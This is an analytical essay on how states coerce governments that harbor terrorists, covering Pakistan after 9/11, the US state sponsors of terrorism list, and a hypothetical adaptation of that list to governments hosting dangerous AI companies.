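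Turkey's pressure on Syria had a similar effect. The Washington Institute cited reports that Syria had expelled 300 to 400 PKK fighters to northern Iraq. The Iraqi government had lost control of the Kurdish areas there, so Turkey could not force it to act and had to send its own troops. Öcalan went from Greece to Russia and then to Italy, where his presence caused a diplomatic crisis with Turkey. In an unscientific poll on a Turkish newspaper's website, two-thirds of respondents thought Turkey had been better off with him waging war from Syria than making propaganda in the West.

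Displacing Öcalan worked for Turkey because Turkey and the United States pressured each of his hosts in turn. Each move left him with less protection, until he ended up in Kenya, where Turkish agents seized him in February 1999. Nobody pursued bin Laden in the same way in 1996, and his move that year gave him more protection.

A group that can choose its next host will look for one that is hard to coerce, either because the host values the group highly or because its government is too weak to act. Pressuring one host at a time can therefore push groups toward the hosts that respond least to pressure. The coercing state can avoid this by demanding that the host arrest or extradite the group's leaders, but the host is more likely to refuse, because this does it more political harm at home than expelling them. In 1996 the United States asked Sudan only to expel bin Laden. Sudanese officials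 later claimed that they had offered to hand him over, but the 9/11 Commission found no credible evidence of such an offer. No American court had indicted him at the time.

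## Pakistan: cooperation under threat

In September 2001 the United States also threatened Pakistan, the Taliban's main patron, with much more effect. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan's Support of the Taliban* describes how Pakistan had, up to 2001, raised money for the Taliban, recruited and trained their fighters, helped plan their offensives and supplied ammunition and fuel. Much of this help went through Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military intelligence service, although Pakistan denied providing any military support. Washington now wanted Pakistan to drop the Taliban and join the war on al-Qaeda, and President Musharraf agreed within about a day.

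### Two meetings in Washington

Mahmud Ahmed, the ISI chief who soon carried the American ultimatum to the Taliban, was in Washington on 11 September as a guest of the CIA. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, called him in at noon the next day. According to a cable published by the National Security Archive, Armitage told him in a 15-minute meeting that Pakistan faced "a black-and-white choice, with no grey," and Mahmud promised "unqualified support." In Frontline's April 2002 interview, *Richard Armitage*, he recalled that when Mahmud wanted to talk about the history of relations between the two countries, he cut him off and said that for both of them history started that day. Armitage warned that demands were coming but made none yet.

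Armitage presented the demands at a second meeting on 13 September, which Pakistan's ambassador, Maleeha Lodhi, also attended. In a second Frontline interview, also titled *Richard Armitage*, he said in July 2006 that he and Powell had written the list without clearing it with the White House. He read out seven points, gave Mahmud a copy and told him it was all or nothing. Mahmud said his president would accept. Armitage wanted to hear that from Musharraf, so Powell telephoned him early that afternoon, and he agreed. The next day, after Musharraf had held long meetings with his commanders, the US embassy reported that he had accepted "without conditions."

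### The "Stone Age" story

In his memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, Musharraf (2006) claims that Armitage also threatened to bomb Pakistan "back to the Stone Age" if it sided with the terrorists. If Armitage made the threat, he made it at the first meeting, before there was a list of demands. Musharraf was not there and relied on what Mahmud told him by telephone.

Armitage denied making the bombing threat. He said in CNN's *Pakistan Threatened?* (2006) that he had never made a threat he couldn't back up and had no authority to make this one. Dawn's *Armitage denies bombing threat* (2006) reported that he suspected Mahmud had given Musharraf an "inflammatory" account. The White House also denied the threat, according to Dawn's *No threat issued* (2006), and Lodhi refused to comment.

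Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani official, suggested how both men could be sincere in *Inside Story of Musharraf-Mahmood Tussle* (Daily Times). In his account, Mahmud took Armitage's warnings about the Taliban to be aimed at Pakistan and didn't make clear to Musharraf that this was his own interpretation. Abbas gives no source, so his account is only a plausible guess.

In any case, Pakistan faced some kind of threat. The 9/11 Commission found that Bush's senior advisers concluded on 13 September that if Pakistan decided not to help, "it too would be at risk." Musharraf wrote that Armitage's language had nothing to do with his decision, because he already assumed the United States would react violently to a refusal.

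### Why Musharraf agreed

Musharraf says he "war-gamed" the United States as an enemy and decided that Pakistan could not resist. The Americans would destroy its army, its economy could not survive an attack, and its people were too divided to fight together. He also worried about India, which had offered the United States its bases. If Pakistan refused to cooperate, India would become the American ally in the region and gain an advantage in Kashmir. He expected the Americans to use an invasion to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons, with India's eager help.

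Musharraf expected the Taliban to lose the war whatever Pakistan did. In the model of a host's choice, the loss from punishment (L) was enormous, and the Taliban's value to Pakistan (V) had just collapsed. India's offer meant that refusal would hurt Pakistan even without American bombing. Musharraf expected only limited protests, and he hoped for debt relief and an end to the isolation that had followed Pakistan's nuclear tests. His memoir is self-serving and he wrote it with hindsight, but the reasoning fits what he did.

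### The seven demands and what came of them

Musharraf's acceptance was not entirely "without conditions." He had told the embassy that they still had "security and technical issues" to settle, and he later wrote that he had refused the second and third demands as they stood. Dawn's *Afghan war caused $10bn loss to Pakistan* summarizes the fullest American record of what Pakistan delivered, a US Central Command report on the first year of the war.

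1. **Stop al-Qaeda at the border, intercept arms shipments and end all logistical support for bin Laden.** Pakistan sent troops to the border, carried out 99 raids and handed 332 people to the United States. They included Abu Zubaydah and Ramzi bin al-Shibh, two of the most wanted members of al-Qaeda. But bin Laden escaped from the mountains of Tora Bora in December 2001, probably into Pakistan's tribal areas. A crisis with India was drawing Pakistani troops to the other side of the country at the time.

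2. **Give blanket overflight and landing rights.** Musharraf says he offered only a narrow corridor, far from any sensitive sites. Central Command counted 57,800 sorties from Pakistan's soil or through its airspace, and said that the corridor took up two-thirds of that airspace.

3. **Give access to territory, including ports, air bases and strategic places on the borders.** Musharraf says he allowed two bases, Shamsi and Jacobabad, for logistics and aircraft recovery only, and no naval ports. Central Command counted five air bases and airfields. It also described 8,000 Marines coming ashore at Pasni, which was a beach landing and so perhaps did not count as the use of a port. Musharraf had reason to minimize his concessions for readers at home. The United States did not ask to send troops into the tribal areas, which Armitage considered "a bridge too far."

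4. **Provide intelligence.** Pakistan completed 2,008 of 2,160 American requests for action against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. That is an impressive total, but it doesn't show what the ISI knew and kept to itself.

5. **Condemn the attacks and curb domestic support for terrorism.** Musharraf condemned the attacks on television on 11 September and later put five leading Islamists under house arrest. He thought the demand to curb all "expressions of support" was ludicrous, because it depended on what counted as support and on the limits of free speech.

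6. **Cut off fuel, other supplies and recruits to the Taliban.** Pakistan was slow to comply. On 8 and 12 October, after the bombing had begun, Pakistani border guards let convoys through the Khyber Pass. Western intelligence officials told Frantz, in *Pakistan Ended Aid to Taliban Only Hesitantly*, that the trucks carried rifles, ammunition and rocket-propelled grenade launchers for the Taliban.

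7. **If the evidence implicated bin Laden and the Taliban went on harboring him, break relations with them, end support for them and help destroy his network.** On 13 November Pakistan was the only country that still recognized the Taliban, Recknagel (2001) reported. The delay was Washington's doing. The Taliban were holding foreign prisoners, including two American women, and Armitage asked Pakistan to keep a line open to them. Pakistan's support for the Taliban is another matter, because it continued long after the prisoners were free.

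### Shelter for the Afghan Taliban

The Taliban's leaders fled to Pakistan when their government fell. The World (2016) carries a reporter's account of a November 2001 airlift in which Pakistani military aircraft flew ISI agents and as many as 4,000 Taliban out of the besieged city of Kunduz. That number is probably too high, since moving that many people would have taken dozens of flights.

The evidence for what happened next is better. A State Department paper for the vice president, included among the cables in National Security Archive (2010), found that some Taliban leaders were operating "with relative impunity" in Pakistani cities and might still have support from the ISI's lower ranks. The journalist Steve Coll told CNN in 2006 that many Taliban leaders were known to be living in Quetta, a large Pakistani city. He said Pakistan had been willing to pursue Arabs, Chechens and Uzbeks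 but had not arrested senior Taliban figures. In August 2007, Musharraf conceded that there was "no doubt" Afghan militants had support from Pakistani soil (Elias 2007, *Pakistan*).

The most serious American accusation came in September 2011, after an attack on the US embassy in Kabul. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the Haqqani network, a powerful Taliban faction. Los Angeles Times' *PAKISTAN* (2011) reports that he called the network "a veritable arm" of the ISI, and that Pakistani officials denied this and warned that Washington could lose an ally. Other American officers said Mullen had meant broad assistance, not necessarily direction, according to Pukhtunkhwa Times (2011). ABC News' *Mullen Stands by His Pakistan Comments* (2011) reports that Mullen told interviewers he would not change "a word."

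That dispute was over whether Pakistan directed the group or only actively sponsored it. The evidence that Pakistan sheltered the group is strong, but the evidence that it ordered particular attacks is much weaker. Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the ISI as the Taliban's main foreign patron after 2001 and treats safe haven as the most important help it gave. An analyst interviewed by Rediff (2021) agreed that Pakistan's sponsorship was constant, but also attributed the Taliban's success to failed American strategy and unpopular Afghan governments.

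### Abbottabad

Bush told CNN in September 2006 that he would "absolutely" send forces into Pakistan if he had good intelligence on where al-Qaeda's leaders were. Musharraf replied that Pakistan's own forces would do the job. On 2 May 2011, under President Barack Obama, American commandos flew in from Afghanistan without telling Pakistan and killed bin Laden in a house in Abbottabad, a garrison town. He had lived there for more than five years, about a mile from Pakistan's main military academy.

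The location made it hard to believe that nobody in authority knew bin Laden was there, but American officials said they had found no evidence that Pakistan's leaders knew. A Pakistani commission of inquiry, whose report leaked in 2013, blamed negligence and incompetence at almost every level of government and could not entirely rule out that some officials had helped him. Pakistan's conduct afterward counts against it. The head of the ISI offered to resign but stayed in his post, while the authorities jailed a doctor who had helped the CIA look for bin Laden. Still, bin Laden's presence is weaker evidence of a deliberate policy than the Taliban's presence, because Pakistan had caught many of his lieutenants and had little obvious use for him.

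### The rewards

The United States rewarded Pakistan almost at once. By mid-November 2001 it had lifted sanctions, and planned aid had risen from about $75 million to well over $1 billion, according to an embassy cable. Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) gives the later totals, in millions of dollars:

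| Fiscal years | Security aid | Economic aid | Military reimbursements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 6,920 | 9,457 | 12,125 | 28,502 |
| 2014 | 371 | 608 | 1,198 | 2,177 |
| 2015 | 343 | 561 | 700 | 1,604 |
| 2016 | 322 | 331 | 550 | 1,203 |
| 2017 | 305 | 285 | 0 | 590 |
| 2018 | 23 | 84 | 0 | 108 |
| All years | 8,284 | 11,326 | 14,573 | 34,183 |

The reimbursements repaid Pakistan for supporting American operations and are technically not aid. They were especially important early on, making up $3.1 billion of the $3.7 billion in security-related payments that Kronstadt (2010) counts for 2002 to 2004 in *Direct Overt U.S. Aid and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2011*. The United States also let Pakistan use some of the economic aid to cancel $1.5 billion of its debt. There were also bounties for captured suspects. Qantara's *Credibility on the Line?* points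 out that the Urdu edition of Musharraf's memoir omits them.

The threat probably did more than the rewards to win Pakistan's agreement in September 2001. Musharraf accepted before the two governments had settled on any sum, although he expected to gain. The rewards mattered more for keeping his cooperation. He told the embassy that his decision would hurt him at home and that he needed to show Pakistan was benefiting. When Frontline asked him in 2006 what was in it for him, he mentioned American money, F-16 fighters and help for the economy.

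Pakistan kept sheltering the Taliban despite the threat and the money. For more than a decade the United States paid Pakistan large sums while complaining about the sanctuaries, so Pakistan had little reason to think the money depended on closing them. Congress then made part of the reimbursements conditional on action against the Haqqani network. From 2015 to 2018 it set aside a total of $1.4 billion that the administration could release only after certifying that Pakistan had met the conditions, and the administration never certified this. Pakistan evidently preferred losing the money to doing what Congress asked.

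In January 2018 President Donald Trump accused Pakistan of "lies & deceit" and of sheltering terrorists, and his administration suspended most security aid. American payments had already been falling for years, as the table shows. The cut did not end Pakistan's support for the Taliban, who retook Kabul in August 2021.

### Pakistan's account

Pakistani governments have long said that the United States blames them for its own failure in Afghanistan and gives them too little credit. Pakistan's army fought a 12-day battle with militants near the Afghan border in March 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2004), and by mid-2006 it had lost 600 to 700 soldiers in the tribal areas, by Armitage's count. Musharraf survived two bombings in which some of his own soldiers were involved. Central Command's report put Pakistan's economic losses in the first year of the war at $10 billion, mostly from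 lost trade, tourism, investment and air traffic. That is several times what the United States paid Pakistan that year, though the estimate probably came from Pakistan.

Pakistan also felt cheated because Washington had not kept the Northern Alliance, which India supported, out of Kabul, despite repeated Pakistani requests. Dawn's *Pakistanis sense US has failed to keep deal* describes a widespread feeling that the Americans had not kept their side of the bargain, even though Pakistan had made substantial financial gains.

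Pakistani officials said they were unable to act against the Taliban. In 2021 Prime Minister Imran Khan said this was hard because most Afghan refugees in Pakistan sympathized with the group. The claim of inability has some merit for the tribal areas. Ronald Neumann, the US ambassador in Kabul, described the Taliban's sanctuary as "beyond the reach of either government." But inability does not explain why Taliban leaders could live in Quetta, a city the government controlled.

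### Why Pakistan helped against one group and sheltered the other

Fear of India is the best single explanation for why Pakistan treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda differently. Pakistan is a narrow country with India along its whole eastern side, so its generals wanted a friendly government in Afghanistan, to the west. The Taliban might provide one again, but al-Qaeda could not, and its members had tried to kill Musharraf. Acting against al-Qaeda was also easier at home. Armitage observed that people in the tribal areas saw its Uzbeks and other foreigners as strangers, while the Taliban were mostly Pashtuns like themselves. In the model, both the group's value to the host (V) and the domestic cost of acting against it (D) were therefore higher for the Taliban.

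Another explanation is that Pakistan's leaders had changed sides but parts of the ISI had not. Armitage believed in 2006 that Musharraf was sincere but that some of his intelligence officers still sympathized with the Taliban. One of the people who had indoctrinated militants for the old policy told the New York Times that "you cannot turn it around so suddenly." This explanation is convincing for the first months, and may explain the October convoys, but it is much less convincing for the next twenty years. Musharraf replaced Mahmud as head of the ISI within weeks of the attacks, so he could control the top of the service when he wanted to, and the shelter continued after he left office in 2008.

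The United States put up with this because it depended on Pakistan. Afghanistan has no coast, and many of the supplies for the war crossed Pakistan by road. After a NATO air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed the routes until July 2012. Congress responded with a mild penalty, refusing reimbursements to Pakistan for the months of the closure. Pakistan had taken the threat of punishment seriously in 2001, but the longer the United States fought in Afghanistan, the harder it became to carry out such a threat without hurting its own war effort.

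Musharraf stood to lose Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2001, but those weapons also made the United States cautious. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed troops on their border, and American officials studied how far a radioactive cloud would drift. Armitage said that far more than bin Laden was at stake at the time. Because the United States was worried about nuclear war between India and Pakistan, it had good reason not to weaken Pakistan over militants on the Afghan border.

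The last explanation is that the United States was paying Pakistan to fight a problem and would stop paying once the problem was gone. Pakistanis had seen this happen before. In November 2001 the US embassy reported a common complaint that America had used Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and then "walked away and deserted us." The fear of losing the money gave Pakistan a reason not to solve the problem too quickly, but probably a minor one, since Pakistan had backed the Taliban for years before the money came and continued to after most of it had gone.

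Pakistan also kept helping against other groups after the money stopped. In early 2025 it arrested a suspect from the Islamic State's Afghan branch and handed him to the United States. That June the head of Central Command called Pakistan "a phenomenal partner" against terrorism, according to Dawn's *US Centcom chief lauds ‘phenomenal partner’ Pakistan in counter-terrorism efforts*, and his successor told Congress much the same in May 2026. By then Pakistan had its own reasons to fight militants, who had carried out more than 1,000 attacks in the west of the country since the start of 2024.

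## The US list of state sponsors of terrorism as a model for AI

The State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism dates from 1979, more than two decades before the harboring doctrine. It lets the United States punish a government for helping terrorists without going to war or proving that the government is responsible for any particular attack. A similar list might be a peaceful way to put pressure on states that host dangerous AI companies. The United States never put Pakistan on the terrorism list, although it complained for years that Pakistan sheltered the Taliban.

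### How a government gets on the list

The list is based on three statutes, which cover foreign aid, arms exports and exports of other sensitive goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021), all three apply when the secretary of state determines that a government "has repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism." None of them defines international terrorism or specifies how many instances of support count as "repeatedly." They set no standard of proof, and the accused government gets no hearing.

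The statutes behind the list also leave open whether shelter counts as support. In 2004 Congress defined support to include sanctuary that a government knowingly tolerates, but it put the definition in an export control law that it repealed almost entirely in 2018. The replacement law, as it appears in the U.S. Code, has no such language. A similar definition remains in a law on the State Department's annual terrorism report, but that law carries no penalties. Congress seems to have dropped the language incidentally when it rewrote export controls, since nothing suggests that it had changed its mind about harboring. A secretary of state may still treat shelter as support.

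The arms export statute is more specific about weapons of mass destruction. Under the U.S. Code's *Transactions with countries supporting acts of international terrorism*, support for terrorism includes willfully helping a person or group to acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The existing list could therefore include a government that repeatedly gave terrorists an AI system to help them design a pathogen, but probably not one that merely let a careless company sell such a system, because the statute requires willful help.

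### What a listed government loses

Listing a country cuts off most American aid to it, and the United States must oppose loans to it from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Listing also bans arms sales to the country. An American who willfully breaks that ban faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Exporters need a license for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, if the goods could add significantly to the country's military potential or help it support terrorism. The government must notify Congress 30 days before it issues such a license. The president can waive the aid and arms bans case by case.

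A listed state can also lose its immunity from lawsuits. American courts ordinarily cannot hear claims against foreign states over killings abroad. The U.S. Code's *Terrorism exception to the jurisdictional immunity of a foreign state* lets American victims, members of the armed forces and US government employees sue a listed state if its officials committed or materially supported torture, murder, hostage-taking or the sabotage of aircraft. Courts can award punitive damages. The state must have been on the list at the time of the act or been added because of it, and victims normally have to sue while it is listed or within six months of its removal.

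Much of the damage from a listing comes from businesses avoiding the country. In 2026 Syria's government described its listing as the last major obstacle to investment, according to The Straits Times' *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (2026).

### Who is on it in December 2026

NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List* named Iran, Cuba and North Korea as the countries remaining on the list in August 2026, and there is no sign of a change since then.

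Syria had been on the list since 1979. In December 2024 rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led one of the main rebel groups, became president. President Trump told Congress on 8 July 2026 that he intended to remove Syria (Cleary Gottlieb, *U.S. Government Removes Syria From List of State Sponsors of Terrorism*, 2026), and the removal took effect on 24 August. Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified it in *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) by saying that Syria had joined the coalition against the Islamic State and acted against al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and groups aligned with Iran. The same day he took al-Sharaa's former group off a separate list of terrorist organizations.

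The Reagan administration listed Cuba as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1982, Obama removed it in 2015 and Trump put it back in January 2021. Biden moved to remove it again in January 2025, but Trump reversed this about a week later, on 20 January, according to The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries are on the State Sponsors*. Biden's decision required 45 days' notice to Congress, so it never took effect. Another removal looks unlikely soon. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on a Cuban state bank for allegedly serving an Iranian lender, as The National's *Marco Rubio accuses Cuba of helping Iran and other 'malign actors'* (2026) reports. Cuba's senior diplomat in Washington said the two governments were not formally negotiating, according to Spetalnick's *Exclusive-Cuba and US maintain ‘channels of communication’ but no negotiations, diplomat says* (2026).

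### How governments get off

The president can take a country off the list by certifying that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that its government does not support terrorism and that it has promised not to. If the leadership is the same, the president can instead certify that the government has given no support for six months and has made the same promise. The second route requires 45 days' notice, during which Congress can block the removal by a joint resolution. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents would need two-thirds of both houses.

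The United States has removed seven governments on eight occasions.

| Government | Removed | Circumstances | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | Iraq was at war with Iran, and Washington feared an Iranian victory | Back on the list in 1990 |
| South Yemen | 1990 | Merged with North Yemen | |
| Iraq | 2004 | The United States had overthrown Saddam Hussein | |
| Libya | 2006 | Had given up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs | |
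| North Korea | 2008 | Talks on dismantling its nuclear weapons program | Back on the list in 2017 |
| Cuba | 2015 | Obama was restoring diplomatic relations | Back on the list in 2021 |
| Sudan | 2020 | Paid compensation to victims and agreed to normal relations with Israel | |
| Syria | 2026 | New government after a civil war | |

Some of these governments had also stopped helping terrorists, but the timing of their removal from the list usually depended on something else. North Korea is the clearest example, because the Bush administration offered removal as part of a nuclear deal. Sudan had expelled bin Laden in 1996, and by the end of Obama's presidency the United States considered it a generally cooperative partner against terrorism. In 2018 the State Department also made respect for human rights and religious freedom a condition of removal. Sudan still had to wait until 2020 and put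 $335 million into escrow for victims of earlier attacks.

Such bargaining can be defended, because a government that wants to leave the list will make concessions, and slowing a nuclear program may matter more than keeping the list accurate. Sudan's compensation also went to people whom terrorists had hurt, so that condition was related to terrorism. But each trade makes the list less useful for its original purpose. Governments gain little by ending support for terrorist groups if Washington keeps them on the list or removes them for other reasons.

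### Mistakes in both directions

Byman found in 2008 that some governments on the list had recently given terrorists almost no help, while serious offenders were missing. Pakistan, whose roads the United States depended on for its war in Afghanistan, is the obvious omission. Afghanistan under the Taliban was never on the list either. Because the United States did not recognize the Taliban as a government, it could not name them as a state sponsor, although Clinton's 1999 sanctions had a similar effect to listing.

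Cuba is the usual example of a government that doesn't belong on the list. Just Security argues that none of the main charges against it fits the statute. Cuba shelters American fugitives, believed to number more than 70 in 2015, but giving criminals refuge is different from providing a base for terrorist operations. It hosted negotiators from the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, at Colombia's request. The State Department stopped classifying what remained of the FARC, another Colombian group, as terrorists in 2021. The sanctions of October 2026 concern a newer accusation, of helping an Iranian bank. That would be help for another listed state, but one would still have to show that the help supported acts of terrorism.

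The statutes also attach the same basic penalties to every listed government, which is why, as Byman complains, a sponsor gains nothing from partial reform. The State Department keeps a milder list of countries "not cooperating fully" against terrorism, which leads only to a ban on arms sales. In May 2026, *Determination and Certification of Countries Not Cooperating Fully with Antiterrorism Efforts* (Rubio, 2026) named Cuba, North Korea, Iran and Venezuela. Only Venezuela was not also listed as a state sponsor, so the milder list barely works as an intermediate step. Syria was not on it, so for over three months the United States formally considered Syria a sponsor of terrorism but not uncooperative against it.

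In practice, presidents vary the severity of sanctions by means other than the list. Trump began lifting most other sanctions on Syria more than a year before he removed it from the list, and the law firm Steptoe noted that some export controls remained afterward. Because these decisions depend on the president's wishes, a listed government cannot predict how much relief a given reform would bring.

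### A list for AI hosts

Nobody appears to have proposed an AI version of the list. The hypothetical one sketched here is meant to show what a drafter would have to decide.

The hardest decision is what conduct should put a government on the list. The test for terrorism is whether a government has repeatedly supported it. A similar test could work for frequent harms, such as cyberattacks that criminals carry out with a company's model, but it wouldn't work for a disaster that happens once, such as humans losing control of a very capable system. The trigger would have to be something the host does, or refuses to do, before the harm occurs. Hosting a frontier AI company shouldn't be enough, any more than having terrorists in the country was enough in 2001. A narrower rule could apply when a company is training models above a stated scale, another government has sent the host written evidence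 of a specific danger, and the host has refused for 90 days either to act or to let outside experts investigate. Such a host would resemble Byman's passive sponsors. Ninety days is fast for diplomacy, but a company could finish training the model in that time.

The evidence would also differ. Everyone agrees that a bombing is harmful, so disputes about terrorism are mostly over whether the government helped. With AI, the company and its host are publicly known, and the dispute would be over whether the model is dangerous. Foreign experts can test a released model, but for an unreleased one they would depend on leaks, the company's disclosures and indirect signs such as a data center's electricity use. The rules could require strong evidence, such as test results that other laboratories have reproduced, before a government is listed for ignoring a dangerous model. It is much easier to prove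 that a government refused to give inspectors access. But a host may have honest reasons to refuse, including military secrets and the fear that inspectors will steal the model for a competitor, so refusal should bring a lighter penalty than ignoring a proven danger.

A single foreign minister could decide quickly, as the US secretary of state does now, but would face the same temptations to protect friends and punish enemies. There would also be a commercial temptation, because the accusing country may have AI companies that would profit if their foreign rivals lost access to chips. It would be safer for technical experts from several countries to publish findings on the danger and the host state's response before governments choose the penalties. Governments could still protect a friend or punish an enemy, but they would have to contradict a public finding to do so.

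Aid and arms bans would mean little to a country rich enough to host a frontier AI company. A ban on advanced chips would matter far more, because companies need tens of thousands of them to train the largest models and very few firms can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A ban would need the cooperation of all three governments. It would also have to cover chipmaking equipment and rented computing power, since a company that cannot import chips can use a data center abroad. Even then it would take effect slowly, because the company would keep the chips it already had. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Those restrictions differ from an AI list because they are mainly meant to slow China's military development,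 and the United States has not offered to lift them if Beijing supervises its AI companies more strictly.

Removing a host state's immunity from lawsuits would help victims of an AI company less than it helps victims of terrorism. Victims of al-Qaeda had little hope of collecting damages from the group itself, so a state with assets was worth suing. An AI company has assets and no immunity, so its victims can sue it directly.

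The rules for removing a state from the list would need the most changes. Six months without support for terrorism is some evidence that a government has changed, but six months without an AI catastrophe is almost no evidence, since there would probably have been none anyway. Removal should instead depend on steps that outsiders can check, such as passing a law that lets a regulator halt a training run and giving independent testers regular access. The listing governments should put these conditions in writing when they list a state, and restore some chip licenses as it meets each one. The listing could also expire after two years unless the experts renewed their finding. This would not prevent political bargains, but it would keep a government from staying on the list for decades because of old accusations.

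### Peer review and the wrongful detention label

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, handles a similar problem more gradually. It sets standards for how governments should combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries review each government and grade both its laws and how well they work. A government with serious gaps can go on what is commonly called the grey list, with an action plan and deadlines. It comes off the list once reviewers have visited and confirmed that it has carried out the plan. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and the task force calls on all countries to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to them. Grey listing brings no automatic sanctions, but foreign banks often become more cautious.

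Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from 2018 to 2022 and left after completing 34 action items. These were more specific than anything the United States got from Pakistan by threatening to cut its aid. But the items concerned money, so Pakistan could complete them without ending its support for the Taliban, who retook Kabul while Pakistan was still on the list. Reviewers of states that host AI companies could make a similar mistake by checking whether a regulator exists and has the right powers but not whether it ever uses them.

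Peer review would solve two problems with the terrorism list, because its ratings come in degrees and no single government controls it. Reviewers would also judge how a host supervises its companies, which is easier to assess than how dangerous a particular model is. However, governments have not yet agreed on a detailed standard for AI that reviewers could apply. Reviews of a country are also years apart, while AI companies release new models every few months, so a host could pass one review and be badly behind by the next.

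The American label for state sponsors of wrongful detention is meant for quicker use. Trump created it by executive order in September 2025 for governments that unjustly hold Americans, often as bargaining chips. The secretary of state decides which governments to name and can choose among penalties that include economic sanctions, visa bans, cuts in aid and limits on Americans' travel to the country. These governments usually do more than sponsor the detention, since they carry it out themselves. An AI list would apply the word "sponsor" to governments that only fail to stop somebody else.

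This label has an advantage over the other two models because the offense is a single act that the government can undo, and everyone can see whether it has released the prisoner. A demand about AI could be nearly as definite if it named one AI model and required the host state to suspend its training or withdraw it from sale. Compliance would be harder to confirm, because a company could keep training the model in secret or under another name. Like the terrorism list, the label also leaves the judgment to one country's secretary of state.

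Peer review works better for ordinary supervision, where hosts differ by degree and most need time and advice more than punishment. It would not help in an emergency, so governments could add a narrow designation, similar to the detention label, only for hosts that have refused a specific written demand about a specific AI model. The expert panel would have to confirm the danger within days, which would be possible only if its members already had access to the company's models.

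## Did the threat reduce state support for terrorism?

Fewer governments sponsor terrorists now than in the 1980s, and most of those that still do give less help. But much of this decline came before Bush announced the harboring doctrine, and the record since then is mixed. Afghanistan is the hardest case for the doctrine's defenders to explain. The Taliban lost power in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda, yet al-Qaeda's leader was living in Kabul within a year of their return to power in August 2021.

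### What would count as success

A threat against host states can deter a government from taking in a terrorist group, compel one that already shelters a group to stop, or lead it only to hide its support. Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to observe, because a government that never sheltered a group may never have wanted to. Compellence involves a visible change of policy, but the host may have made that change for other reasons. A host that hides its support also appears to have stopped until someone finds the group.

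Concealment can still help the country that terrorists target. A host that must deny a group's presence can't easily let it run large camps or give press conferences, as bin Laden did in Afghanistan. But hidden shelter is still harboring, and a count of open sponsors won't include it.

The number of terrorist attacks is a poor measure of whether the threat worked. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin 2024) distinguishes deterrence from action taken to defeat a group, even if both lead to fewer attacks. By the end of 2002, governments around the world had captured more than 3,000 al-Qaeda leaders and followers, according to *Patterns of Terrorism 2002* (Levitt 2003). Those arrests weakened al-Qaeda whether or not any host state feared the United States.

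### The decline before 2001

*State-Sponsored Terrorism* (2014), by the political scientist Stephen Collins, divides the history of state support into a peak in the 1970s and 1980s, an intermediate phase from 1990 to 2001 and a low phase since then. Collins finds that both the number of sponsors and the amount of support they gave fell steadily. The start of the low phase in 2001 is consistent with the doctrine having had some effect, but the doctrine can't explain the earlier fall.

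The end of the Cold War is the obvious other explanation for the decline in state support for terrorism. The Soviet Union and its allies had armed several of the main sponsors and protected them diplomatically. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, those sponsors had less money and fewer weapons to pass on to terrorist groups, and no superpower to protect them from the United States.

The earlier decline makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose there were 15 active sponsors in 1985, 10 in 1993 and 5 in 2001 (invented numbers). A fall to 3 by 2009 would look like a success for the doctrine, although the number had been falling faster before it. The slower fall wouldn't prove that the doctrine had failed either, since the last few sponsors are probably the most committed.

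The US list of state sponsors of terrorism shrank from seven countries in September 2001 to three in December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the doctrine worked. Of the four countries removed and not relisted, only Libya plausibly gave in to pressure and kept its government.

### Strikes and sanctions against Libya

The United States imposed broad sanctions on Libya in January 1986 and bombed it that April, after a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. The UN Security Council added its own sanctions in 1992. Collins used this sequence in *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism* to compare the effects of military force, sanctions by one country and sanctions by many.

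After the American measures of 1986, Libya supported fewer attacks, but they killed many more people. Most of the deaths came from two airliner bombings. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 killed 270 people, and that of a French airliner over Niger in September 1989 killed 170. The American policy therefore looks successful only if it is judged by the number of attacks rather than the number of deaths. Two bombings are too few to show that the strikes made Libyan-backed attacks deadlier, but they do show that the strikes had not frightened Libya into stopping.

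The UN sanctions cut Libya's air links and arms imports, and the Security Council tightened them in 1993. Collins finds that Libya then essentially dismantled its program of support for terrorists. Nobody linked Libya to an attack on Americans in the following decade. He attributes the change to the breadth of the sanctions, which left Libya with few other countries to turn to.

This is good evidence that Libya changed before 2001, but weaker evidence of why it changed. The American strikes and sanctions came within months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated. The Soviet Union, Libya's main arms supplier, dissolved about three months before the UN acted. Earlier pressure may also have taken years to work. A study of one country can't rule out these explanations, though the timing fits Collins's account.

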